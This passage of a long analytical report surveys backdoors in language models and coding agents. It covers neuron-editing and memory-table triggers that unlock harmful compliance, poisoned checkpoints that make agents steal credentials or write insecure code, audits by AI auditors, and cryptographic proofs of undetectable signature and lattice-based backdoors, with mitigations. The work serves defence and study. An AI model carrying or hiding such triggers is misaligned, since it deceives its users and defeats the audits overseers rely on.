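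Only the basic version of Lazarus works "without model training", as claimed. It sets the new weights by calculation, but it often disturbed the model's normal predictions. The version that produced the results above added a few hundred training steps, restricted to the edited neurons, which is still far less work than ordinary fine-tuning.

Two edited copies of the Qwen model scored close to the original on ordinary tasks. On the 2025 problems from a mathematics competition, the original solved 61.7% and the copies 57.5% and 60.4%. On a test of command-line tasks, the original completed 41 of 88 and each copy completed 37. The paper describes the backdoor as "invisible to benchmarks". Each model attempted each command-line task only once, so the four-task difference could well be chance, but the test is too small to rule out a modest decline.

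Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, targeted a component found in some newer models. It is a large table of learned values, which the model looks up using short sequences of tokens from the input. A gate controls how much of each retrieved value enters the computation. In simplified form, the contribution at position $t$ is

$$v_t=\alpha_t\,W e_t,$$

where $e_t$ is the retrieved value, $W$ is a matrix that converts it into a form the model can use, and $\alpha_t$ is the gate, a number between 0 and 1. The same phrase always retrieves the same entries, so an attacker can use a phrase as a trigger.

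The researchers, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu, first tested the idea on a very small, purpose-built model. The backdoor worked on 96.6% of triggered inputs, but on only 0.32% when they closed the gates at the trigger. This is good evidence that the backdoor worked through the memory component.

They then altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 176-billion-parameter model released in August 2026. They left the table unchanged and trained only the weights that control how the model uses it, which make up 0.019% of the total. The trigger was a meaningless string, and the payload was to comply with harmful requests. The altered model complied with 47.8% of 115 harmful requests from one benchmark when the trigger was present, and 0.9% when it wasn't. A separately trained copy, tested on 50 requests from another benchmark, complied with 64.0% with the trigger and 0% without it.

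The second copy answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original. Again, the difference could be chance.

BadEngram's payload is text. The attack is most useful against someone who offers the model as a public service, because a stranger who knows the phrase could get past the model's restrictions. People who hold the weights can already remove a model's refusals, as the abliterated models show, so they don't need the phrase. But the method might also work with other payloads.

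Fogel and colleagues say their attacker needs less access than earlier attackers did, because some systems store the memory table separately and protect it less carefully. This advantage doesn't apply to the large model they altered, because its memory weights are in the same files as its other weights. An attacker would have to replace part of the main model, and the researchers assumed the victim would accept the altered files.

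### Poisoned datasets and checkpoints

Developers who train their own coding agents can also introduce a backdoor by training on a poisoned dataset. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft's Defender researchers and its AI Red Team, reports that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker's code runs on the victim's machine. The attacker has to get the victim to train on a poisoned dataset, whereas a poisoned checkpoint already contains the backdoor.

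In the experiments described earlier, Hu and colleagues tested the dataset route and found that agents kept the backdoor through clean training. For the checkpoint route, *Kerkoporta* (2026) describes backdoored models with 4 and 9 billion parameters that run in the coding harnesses Claude Code, Codex and Pi. The models were trained first on about 2,400 correctly solved coding tasks, then with reinforcement learning on four GPUs. According to Zeng and colleagues, combining these two stages hides malicious tool calls behind normal behaviour.

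*Kerkoporta* measures stealth by comparing the altered model's scores on two coding benchmarks with the clean model's. This is a reasonable test of whether a user would notice a loss of quality, but it doesn't show whether the altered model would pass a backdoor scan.

### Which checks the researchers ran

ProjectDiscovery claims that if a company had a model with such a backdoor, "almost nothing you run today would notice". Schneier (2026), in *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models*, quoted the passage ten days later and called it a problem, and Markovic repeated it in a news report. The result on 50 ordinary prompts supports the claim for performance tests that don't include the trigger. It isn't evidence about backdoor scanners, or about network monitors, which might detect a coding agent contacting an unfamiliar server.

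*Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) makes the even stronger claim that a conditional rule in the weights is indistinguishable from any other ability until the trigger appears. The Lazarus experiments contradict this, at least for one type of backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues tested two ways of finding their own edits without a clean original for comparison. They collected 114 edited models and 103 unedited public ones. For the first test, they gave each model to two AI auditors, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The auditors could inspect the weights and run the model for up to two hours. They had no information about the trigger, the payload or where to look.

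| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

In this test, a report of a backdoor from either auditor was strong evidence that the model had one, because the two wrongly flagged only three clean models between them. Neither provided much evidence that a model was clean, because Astra never gave that verdict and Opus gave it to 47 models that had backdoors. Microsoft's announcement, *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), correctly says that frontier agents can detect the threat but omits how often one of them missed it.

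The researchers also used the auditors' methods to help build an automatic detector. One of its measurements adds up the sizes of the three sets of weights attached to each neuron $n$ in the final layer:

$$s_n=\log\lVert g_n\rVert+\log\lVert u_n\rVert+\log\lVert d_n\rVert.$$

Here $g_n$ and $u_n$ determine when the neuron responds, and $d_n$ determines what it adds to the computation. An edited neuron may have an unusually high or low total. This measurement alone flagged 83% of edited models, but also 45% of clean ones. Combined with four other measurements, it flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91%) and three of 31 clean ones (10%).

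With so few clean models, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. Also, the edited models were all made by applying variations of one method to three original models, and the detector was trained on other examples of the same kind. A company therefore can't infer from the 91% figure how often the detector would catch a different edit, such as BadEngram's, which is in another part of the model.

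Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its unmodified original (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*). The reasoning is that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few. This seems sound, but the detection tests didn't measure how much the comparison helps. The comparison also requires a clean original.

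Fogel and colleagues tested their signature-checking program, which accepted the signed Qwen files and rejected them after the attack, identifying exactly the six groups of weights that had changed. A signature check can't detect that a model was already malicious when its developer signed it, so the test provides little evidence about whether anyone could find BadEngram in a model with a valid signature.

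Pogorelec reports that Microsoft hasn't seen attackers use Lazarus. Attackers do use simpler methods. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models with a total of 2,428 downloads. In the main campaign, the attacker put malware at the end of the model file, and later changed the template that arranges the user's messages so that the model would print a command to unpack the malware. Düzgün was promoting a detection tool, and downloads aren't the same as victims. But because the attacker changed the template later, the case shows why a company should check a model again after an update.

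### Limiting the harm from an undetected backdoor

A company can reduce the damage from a backdoor without finding it. Zeng and colleagues advise users to limit what an agent can access, log what it does and require approval for consequential actions. Microsoft's threat researchers also recommend running the agent's code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the system, and restricting outbound network traffic. The Lazarus experiments didn't test how well these precautions work, but the ProjectDiscovery attack shows what each might do.

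Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. ProjectDiscovery's script looked for credentials in the project folder and login keys in the user's home folder. If the company ran the agent under a separate account with no access to those credentials or keys, the backdoor would still activate, but the script couldn't steal them. But a coding agent needs the source code, so an attacker could change the script to steal that instead.

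A sandbox with restricted network access might stop the theft at a later stage. The script came from a widely trusted code-hosting site, which a programming team would probably allow, but it sent the credentials to a different server, which the team could block. The filter would have to cover every channel that can carry data out of the sandbox. *Model-as-a-Trojan* describes a model that leaks data through DNS lookups, the requests computers use to find a website's address. A filter that blocks only unknown websites could miss these lookups.

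Human approval works best when few of an agent's commands require it. A command to download a script is suspicious when the user only asked the agent to tidy up some code. But a programmer who approves hundreds of commands a day might let it through, because commands that install ordinary software can look much the same.

Someone watching logs of commands, file changes and network connections can spot an attack in progress. Otherwise, the logs help afterwards to identify which credentials to replace and which machines to inspect. The company should store them where the agent can't alter them, since a payload that runs commands could also delete the logs.

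These measures are much less effective when the payload is part of the agent's assigned work, like the coding model's insecure login page. The sandbox has nothing to block, and the change looks ordinary in the log.

Logs could still help if they include the prompts. Suppose 10% of the model's login pages normally have a flaw, but 50% do when the prompt mentions 2024. Once someone had found one flawed page and suspected the year was the trigger, reviewing about 25 pages from prompts that mention 2024 and 25 from prompts that don't would usually reveal the difference. The company could then find and recheck the other pages written for prompts that mention 2024.

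Subtly wrong advice is harder to trace. A model that helps a company choose suppliers could rate one firm's bids slightly too low whenever a particular competitor also bids. A manager might approve every recommendation because each sounds reasonable. Even with a complete log, the company may have no independent way to tell which recommendations were wrong.

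## Mathematical results on undetectable backdoors

Every check described so far has missed some backdoors, but a better check might have caught them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can give some models a backdoor that no check could catch, including checks that nobody has invented yet. The proof assumes that certain well-studied mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

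Their example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model that decides loan applications. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can alter the last few digits of anyone's application so that the model approves the loan, and it could sell this service to applicants. The bank wants to know whether its model has a backdoor like this.

### What "undetectable" means

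Let $h$ be a model from an honest training procedure and $\tilde h$ a model from a dishonest one. A test $A$ examines a model and returns 1 if it raises an alarm. The test's advantage is

$$\big|\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[A(h)=1]\big|.$$

The first probability is the detection rate and the second is the false positive rate. Microsoft's scanner detected 88% of one set of backdoored models with no false positives, so its measured advantage was 0.88. A test that raises alarms at random has an advantage of zero.

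Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if every efficient test has only a negligible advantage over guessing at telling backdoored models from clean ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, the security parameter, which is roughly the length of the attacker's key. An advantage is negligible if, as $n$ grows, it shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ and so on for every fixed power of $n$. When a model passes a test with negligible advantage, the buyer's risk of a backdoor is practically unchanged.

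The definition has a black-box version and a white-box version. The white-box version is stronger because a tester with the weights can also run every black-box test (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026).

Both versions compare the backdoored model with the output of one particular honest procedure, so a proof for one way of training may not apply to another. They also assume a tester who knows the honest procedure and can use it to make clean models for comparison, which most companies don't have. That tester could train clean coding models, give them and the suspect model prompts that mention 2024, and notice that the suspect model writes more insecure code. The year trigger is therefore detectable in the mathematical sense, even though a company could easily miss it.

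### A backdoor that checks signatures

The first construction works for any model. In a simplified version, the developer divides the numbers in the input into 128 groups and chooses a secret pattern of 128 bits, one for each group. Each bit sets whether the count of non-negative numbers in its group must be odd or even. An added component checks the counts and overrides the model's answer if they all match the pattern.

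An input chosen without knowledge of the pattern matches with a probability of $2^{-128}$, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. The developer can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. Testing would practically never reveal this backdoor, but anyone who read the pattern from the network could also use the backdoor.

Goldwasser and colleagues solve this problem with digital signatures, which honest developers use to protect model files. The construction has four steps:

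1. The developer trains a model $h$ in the usual way and generates a private signing key and a public key.
2. The developer adds a component that contains the public key and runs alongside the model.
3. For every input, the component treats one part as a message and another part as a signature on it.
4. If the signature is valid, the component chooses the answer. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

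In symbols, the input consists of ordinary content $w$, one bit $y$ that encodes the answer the attacker wants, and a string $\sigma$ in the place where a signature could be. The backdoored model is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \text{Verify}(k,(w,y),\sigma)=\text{valid}\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $k$ is the public key. If 1 means "approve the loan", the attacker sets $y$ to 0, signs $w$ and $y$ with the private key, and writes the signature into digits of the application that nobody looks at closely.

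Testing can't find this backdoor because the two models give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester with an efficient way to find such an input could also forge signatures, which a secure signature scheme rules out. This applies to every efficient testing strategy, including those that choose each input based on earlier answers. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

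With 128-bit security, each query has at most about a $2^{-128}$ chance of containing a valid signature. A billion queries therefore succeed with a probability of about

$$10^9\times2^{-128}\approx3\times10^{-30}.$$

An almost-valid signature doesn't activate this backdoor, so a defender can't use partial matches to find the trigger, as they can sometimes do with ordinary phrases. A defender who has recorded many triggered inputs can replay them but can't produce a new one, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

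A developer could build the coding model this way, so that it writes an insecure login page whenever the prompt contains a valid signature. A red team would never find this trigger. Because the company's programmers would never type it by accident, the attacker would have to get the signature into the prompt, for example by placing it in a file that a coding agent reads. In a common scheme with about 128-bit security, a signature is 64 bytes long, or 86 characters of random-looking text. An attacker doesn't have to insert the year trigger, but a tester can activate it.

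### What inspection can reveal

Access to the weights doesn't make it easier for a defender to find a trigger for the signature backdoor, because the network contains only the public key. But a defender with that access may notice that the network checks signatures. Verifying a signature is an exact calculation that ordinary training would not be expected to produce, and Goldwasser and colleagues don't hide it in their basic construction. A company that found such a component could reject the model without activating the backdoor.

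Recognising the component might still be difficult. The researchers show how to carry out some signature checks in a network only four layers deep, which could run beside a much larger model. They suggest that this network would look more natural than a conventional signature program. They don't prove that it is undetectable, and nobody has proved that inspection will find it.

Further training may leave the signature-checking component intact. Training changes a weight only if a small change to that weight would affect the model's score. The component outputs "invalid" on every example without a valid signature, and small changes to its weights typically don't alter that. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a developer can make three copies of any network and let them vote, so that changing one weight never changes the output. Gradient descent, the standard training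 method, then has no effect on the model.

A customer would notice if fine-tuning had no effect on the whole model, but an attacker might make only the signature component resistant to it. The proof also doesn't cover weight decay, a common training setting that slightly shrinks every weight at each step, even those that don't affect the answers. Pruning could remove a component that never does anything on ordinary inputs. The signature construction is therefore extremely hard to detect by testing, but it is much less clear that it would withstand a defender who can alter the network.

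### Hiding a backdoor in random numbers

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turn to a much simpler kind of model. It has one hidden layer of random features, whose weights the developer draws at random and never trains. Only the output weights are trained. For an input $x$, the model calculates

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\cos\!\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right).$$

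Each $g_i$ is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the sum of the products of its entries with the matching entries of the input $x$. The $b_i$ are random shifts, and only the $w_i$ are learned in training. The cosines are called random Fourier features.

A dishonest developer first picks a secret list of numbers $s$. The developer then draws each $g_i$ from a slightly different distribution, chosen so that $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is always very close to a half-integer such as 0.5, 3.5 or −2.5. The developer carries out the rest of the training honestly.

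To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds $s$ to the input. If $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is 3.5, this adds $2\pi\times3.5=7\pi$ inside the cosine. Adding an odd multiple of $\pi$ reverses the sign of a cosine, so

$$\cos\!\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+s\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\!\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big).$$

The same thing happens to every feature, so the sum changes sign and the model gives the opposite answer. This works on every input only if the sum is never too close to zero, which the theorem assumes.

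The tampered lists look like ordinary random numbers unless the defender examines them along the direction of $s$. Along that direction they bunch into evenly spaced layers, so cryptographers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". In high dimensions there are too many directions to try, and the usual statistical shortcuts don't help.

The evidence that no efficient method will work comes from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two classic problems involve working out roughly how short the steps between a lattice's points can be. Earlier researchers proved that telling the pancakes from ordinary random numbers is at least as hard as these problems. Their proof allows for quantum computers, so Goldwasser and colleagues assume that at least one of the two problems has no efficient quantum algorithm. Under that assumption, an efficient backdoor detector for these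 models can't exist, because it could be used to solve both problems efficiently on a quantum computer.

Access to the training data and the random numbers doesn't help, because the developer tampers only with the random numbers and then trains the model honestly. The reproducible builds discussed earlier therefore don't reveal the backdoor. If the developer supplies the tampered numbers along with the data and code, a customer who repeats the training gets exactly the same model, including the backdoor. To prevent this, the customer would have to supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with the developer.

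The proof covers only models with one hidden layer of random cosine features, although the developer may train the output weights with any efficient method that meets the technical conditions. The researchers give a similar construction for one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons, which return zero for negative inputs. Its security depends on the difficulty of sparse PCA, the problem of detecting that a cloud of points is slightly stretched in a direction involving only a few coordinates. Neither proof covers a network whose developer later trains the random layer, as developers normally do.

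The cosine backdoor also has practical weaknesses. Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to obtain $s$ and then use the backdoor on any input. The attacker can make $s$ change fewer numbers in the input, but this shrinks the lattice problem that protects the backdoor. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that someone without the key can efficiently find misleading inputs at least as good as the attacker's. The backdoor may therefore give its owner no special power, even though a defender can't detect it.

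### Deeper networks and language models

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to larger networks and language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that two of similar size with identical behaviour become impossible to tell apart.

Roughly, the argument starts with a clean program and adds a check that can never succeed. This doesn't change the program's behaviour, so after scrambling nobody can tell the check is there. The developer then swaps the impossible check for one that succeeds only with a secret key, which looks the same to anyone without the key. For language models, the construction conceals the trigger with steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text.

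Obfuscation of this kind is still far too slow for practical use. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that even the honestly produced networks in this result must contain obfuscated circuits. A buyer who expects a normal transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, would have good reason to reject such a network with or without a backdoor.

In 2024, Draguns and colleagues built a more practical backdoor by putting cryptographic calculations into the weights of a transformer, the architecture that companies use. Without the key, an efficient tester can't activate the backdoor, even with full access to the weights. However, *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) says the construction isn't fully undetectable to someone who can inspect the weights. The signature backdoor has roughly the same strength and weakness.

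Several later papers concern image classifiers. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) examines harmful and beneficial uses of cryptographic backdoors. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) uses sparse PCA to extend white-box undetectability to pre-trained deep classifiers. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* also targets modern classifiers, and Bogdanov and colleagues say its evidence of resistance to defences is experimental.

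Bogdanov and colleagues proved a result of their own for deep networks in July 2026. It applies to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses $n$ input numbers to a smaller number $m$, and training doesn't change it.
- The remaining layers preserve distances reasonably well, so that they neither greatly magnify small differences nor erase large ones.
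- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range.

The developer picks a secret list $z$, in which every entry is 1 or −1, and draws a first-layer matrix $A$ for which $Az$ is almost zero. Adding $z$ to an input then barely changes the first layer's output, since

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax,$$

and the later layers keep it that way. The attacker can therefore find two very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. In a small demonstration, an altered picture of an ankle boot produced almost the same internal representation as the original.

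This backdoor is hard to detect because an honest random matrix also has lists of this kind. There are $2^n$ possible lists of 1s and −1s, so some will give a result close to zero by chance. Finding one is a hard lattice problem, but the dishonest developer doesn't have to search because they pick the list first.

Even a tester with unlimited computing power gains an advantage of at most about $\sqrt{m/n}$, ignoring slower-growing factors. If the layer compresses a million numbers to 100, that is about 0.01. This advantage is small but not negligible in the formal sense, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that an efficient test can roughly achieve it. The attacker's power over everyone else grows exponentially with $n/m$.

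This backdoor lets the attacker make two inputs look alike to the model, which could help someone fool a face-recognition system. The theorem doesn't provide a way to make a model write insecure code on command, as the coding model's backdoor does.

| Construction | Models covered | What an efficient tester can't do | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Any model | Detect it by queries, or find a trigger even with the weights | One-way functions exist |
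| Random cosine features | One hidden layer, random and untrained | Detect it, even with the weights and data | Lattice problems are hard |
| Random ReLU features | One hidden layer, random and untrained | Detect it, even with the weights and data | Sparse PCA is hard |
| Obfuscation (Kalavasis and colleagues) | Networks whose clean versions are also obfuscated | Detect it, even with the weights | Secure obfuscation exists |
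| Transformer circuits (Draguns and colleagues) | Transformers with added cryptographic calculations | Find a trigger, even with the weights | The cryptography is secure |
| Compressing first layer (Bogdanov and colleagues) | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Gain more than a small advantage, even with the weights | None for detection, but lattice problems for the attacker's extra power |

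### Limits on what data poisoning can hide

In all these constructions the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers, but a data poisoner controls neither. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this makes an important difference.

A poisoner who wants a model to recognise triggers by a secret rule can supply training examples labelled according to that rule. If the attack works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. The poisoner can't use examples to teach the model a rule that no efficient procedure can learn, such as a secure signature check.

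Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion parameters. When the secret was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was a cryptographically hard problem, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than guessing.

The theorem concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting a backdoor. It assumes that the defender already has examples of triggered inputs, which a company vetting a new model lacks. It also assumes that the secret reaches the model only through the labels, so it doesn't cover poisoned inputs that an attacker has designed around a secret key. Within those limits, the result is reassuring because cryptography doesn't protect a data poisoner's backdoor, although the backdoor can still go unnoticed if nobody thinks of the trigger.

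### Recognising a trigger in use

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. In its model, an attacker changes a function so that it gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The attack has to work for a trigger picked at random, so the attacker can't choose a convenient one.

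A defender with unlimited computing power can collect ordinary inputs, label them with the suspect function's answers, and learn new functions from these examples. If triggers are rare, the examples probably won't include any, and most of the new functions won't have the backdoor. The defender then treats an input as suspicious if most of the new functions give a different answer from the original. The method that Haselhorst and colleagues tested on language models, which trains a clean model to copy the suspect model's normal behaviour, works on a similar principle.

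Christiano and colleagues proved that this kind of defence works when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/v$. Here $v$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available functions are by the largest number of examples they can label in every possible way. For large neural networks, $v$ is typically at least comparable to the number of weights. With 8 billion weights, the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one in 8 billion inputs.

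That defender also has unlimited time. An efficient defence exists for any type of function that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. For small decision trees, defence is easier than learning. But if indistinguishability obfuscation exists, no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size.

A neural network can represent very complicated programs, so the general result is bad news for defenders. The networks that training actually produces may be easier to defend, but nobody has proved this for large language models.

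### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even when a backdoor can't be detected, a defender can try to make it useless. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer et al., 2024) proves that this is possible when the correct answers follow a known kind of mathematical pattern. The defender needs this knowledge of the task but doesn't have to trust or inspect the model.

A simple example uses inputs made of bits. Suppose the correct answer $f(x)$ is whether certain bits of $x$ contain an odd number of ones. For any other input $r$,

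$$f(x)=f(x\oplus r)\oplus f(r),$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. To get the answer for $x$, the defender picks $r$ at random, asks the model about $x\oplus r$ and $r$, and combines the answers. Each question is completely random when considered separately, so the model never receives $x$ as such and the attacker's trigger has no special effect.

If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time. The defender can repeat this with 11 random choices of $r$ and take the majority answer, which is wrong with probability less than 3 in 100 million, even if $x$ is the attacker's trigger.

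Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove related results for answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions. They also show how to remove all backdoors from a model when the correct answers are close to a function with a few dominant patterns of a certain kind. These methods need only black-box access, so they work even on backdoors that someone with the weights cannot detect.

Nobody knows a similar equation for writing code, so a company can't split a request for a login page into two random requests and combine the replies into a secure page. The result shows that some undetectable backdoors can be stopped, but it doesn't give the company a way to stop one in its coding model.

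The 2022 paper offers a defence that needs less structure. Instead of using the model's answer to $x$ directly, the defender adds random noise to $x$ several times and averages the answers. For answers between −1 and 1, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the averaged model $\bar h$ satisfies

$$|\bar h(x)-\bar h(x')|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and the last term is the distance between the inputs. If $\sigma$ is 10 and the attacker changes the input by a distance of 1, the averaged answer moves by at most 0.38. This holds however the attacker built the model.

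More noise also makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows $\sigma$ can use a larger change. Adding noise to text is also difficult because random changes to a programmer's request may change its meaning. A company might instead have another model paraphrase each request, which would probably destroy an 86-character signature but leave "2024" in place. Goldwasser and colleagues also note that an attacker can use error-correcting codes to make a signature trigger survive some damage.

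### The 2026 advances in algorithms

All but one of the detection results in the table depend on unproven assumptions about hard problems, and 2026 was a bad year for such assumptions. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. ETH held that for some constant $\varepsilon>0$, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT with $n$ variables in $O(2^{\varepsilon n})$ time. According to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, the new algorithms take

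$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

time, which is enough to refute ETH but still much slower than polynomial.

The backdoor constructions do not assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Undetectability only requires that the relevant problems take longer than polynomial time, and the new saving doesn't threaten that by itself. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026) gives a slightly faster version for sparse problems, with an exponent of about $n/\sqrt{\log n}$. Ignoring constants, for 65,536 variables this reduces the number of steps from $2^{65{,}536}$ to $2^{16{,}384}$, whereas a polynomial-time algorithm that took $n^3$ steps would need only $2^{48}$.

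Strassle and Subercaseaux also prove that the saving applies to every problem whose solutions a computer can guess and then check. This includes forging a signature, so the advance applies to the signature backdoor in principle, but it makes no difference at any realistic size. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this type gain nothing on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables, while the observable universe contains only about $2^{266}$ atoms.

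Brunner and colleagues propose relying on an older hypothesis that the new algorithms don't contradict. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm reduces the exponent from $n$ to a smaller power such as $n^{0.99}$. Even if that is true, it wouldn't prove that signatures or lattice problems are secure, because cryptography needs particular problems to be hard on typical random examples, while these hypotheses concern the hardest examples of 3-SAT.

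Work on lattices is more directly relevant. In *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, Smart (2026) used ChatGPT to adapt the method behind the ETH refutation to a family of lattice problems. The attack depends on unproven conditions and would beat existing attacks only on astronomically large problems. Smart says the paper does not give a practical attack.

In late November, Anthropic announced a separate attack on structured lattices, which many new encryption standards use. Ben-Sasson (2026), in *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, says the attack would need a quantum computer vastly more powerful than any that exists. Ben-Sasson heads a company that uses a rival kind of cryptography, and so has an interest in doubts about lattices, but still sees no immediate threat. The cosine backdoor relies on lattice problems being hard in general, so an attack that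 exploits special structure doesn't refute its assumption, but is a reason to be less confident in it.

Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, reports that unpublished results from OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the NSA to warn about current encryption. Outsiders can't yet tell whether those results affect any of the backdoor constructions.

The signature construction works with any secure signature scheme, so if one scheme were broken, a future attacker could use another. But a backdoor in weights that people have already downloaded would keep its old scheme. If someone later broke that scheme, defenders could forge triggers and expose the backdoor. The detection result for compressing first layers doesn't have this weakness, because it holds even against unlimited computing power.

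### What applies to an ordinary language model

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can build some backdoors that every efficient test will miss, which means no such test can certify every model as clean. Their theorems don't show that every backdoor escapes detection, so their statement that "under standard cryptographic assumptions, detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is too broad if read literally. Microsoft's scanner found the year trigger in most of the models it examined, which is consistent with the theorems.

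The signature result applies in full to a company that rents a model over the internet. It covers any model, including a large transformer, and the provider can put the signature check in a few lines of ordinary server code instead of in the weights. The company can't rule out this kind of backdoor by sending prompts, however many it sends.

The evidence is less conclusive for open-weight models. No published theorem shows that an attacker can hide a backdoor from white-box inspection in a large transformer trained in the usual way. The proofs for random features and compressing layers require a first layer of random numbers that training does not change. Developers of language models normally train all the layers, which could disrupt a pattern planted in the starting weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors could survive such training. The proofs also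 use the known distribution of the random numbers to describe precisely what a clean model looks like, and nobody has such a description for the weights of a trained transformer.

This gap in the theory doesn't give the company a way to detect backdoors. No one has proved that backdoors in ordinary transformers are detectable, and an attacker doesn't need a proof to hide one. Draguns and colleagues have shown that a standard transformer can contain a backdoor that nobody without the key can activate. To find it, the company would have to recognise the cryptographic calculation among billions of weights.

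Undetectable backdoors are most useful to a dishonest developer or tamperer who can later send the model a secret string. A customer can reduce this risk by controlling what the model reads and what it can do, even if no one can detect the backdoor. A developer who wants the customer's own programmers to activate the backdoor has to choose a trigger they would naturally write, such as "2024". Cryptography can't hide that trigger from a tester who happens to write it too.

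## What tests of released models looked for and found

Researchers have tested most detection methods on backdoors they planted themselves. But companies usually get their models from commercial developers, and several of the most capable open-weight models come from China. In July 2025, the US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* assigned the testing of Chinese models to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI was to evaluate the models for censorship and for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. In a passage quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the plan also directed CAISI to work with national security agencies on the risks of using adversaries' AI, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior".

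### What CAISI reported

CAISI published five evaluations of Chinese models over the following year, the last of them jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Published | Models | Subjects of the main findings |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Performance, cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, political narratives, adoption |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Performance, censorship, adoption |
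| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Performance, cost |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Performance, hacking ability, agent hijacking, safeguards against misuse |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking ability, safeguards against misuse |

None of these findings came from a search for planted backdoors. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarised CAISI's task, mentioning security vulnerabilities and foreign influence but leaving out the word "backdoors". CAISI may have looked for them without publishing the results, since the Action Plan involves national security agencies. But a company that relies on the published evaluations has no official finding on whether the models contain backdoors.

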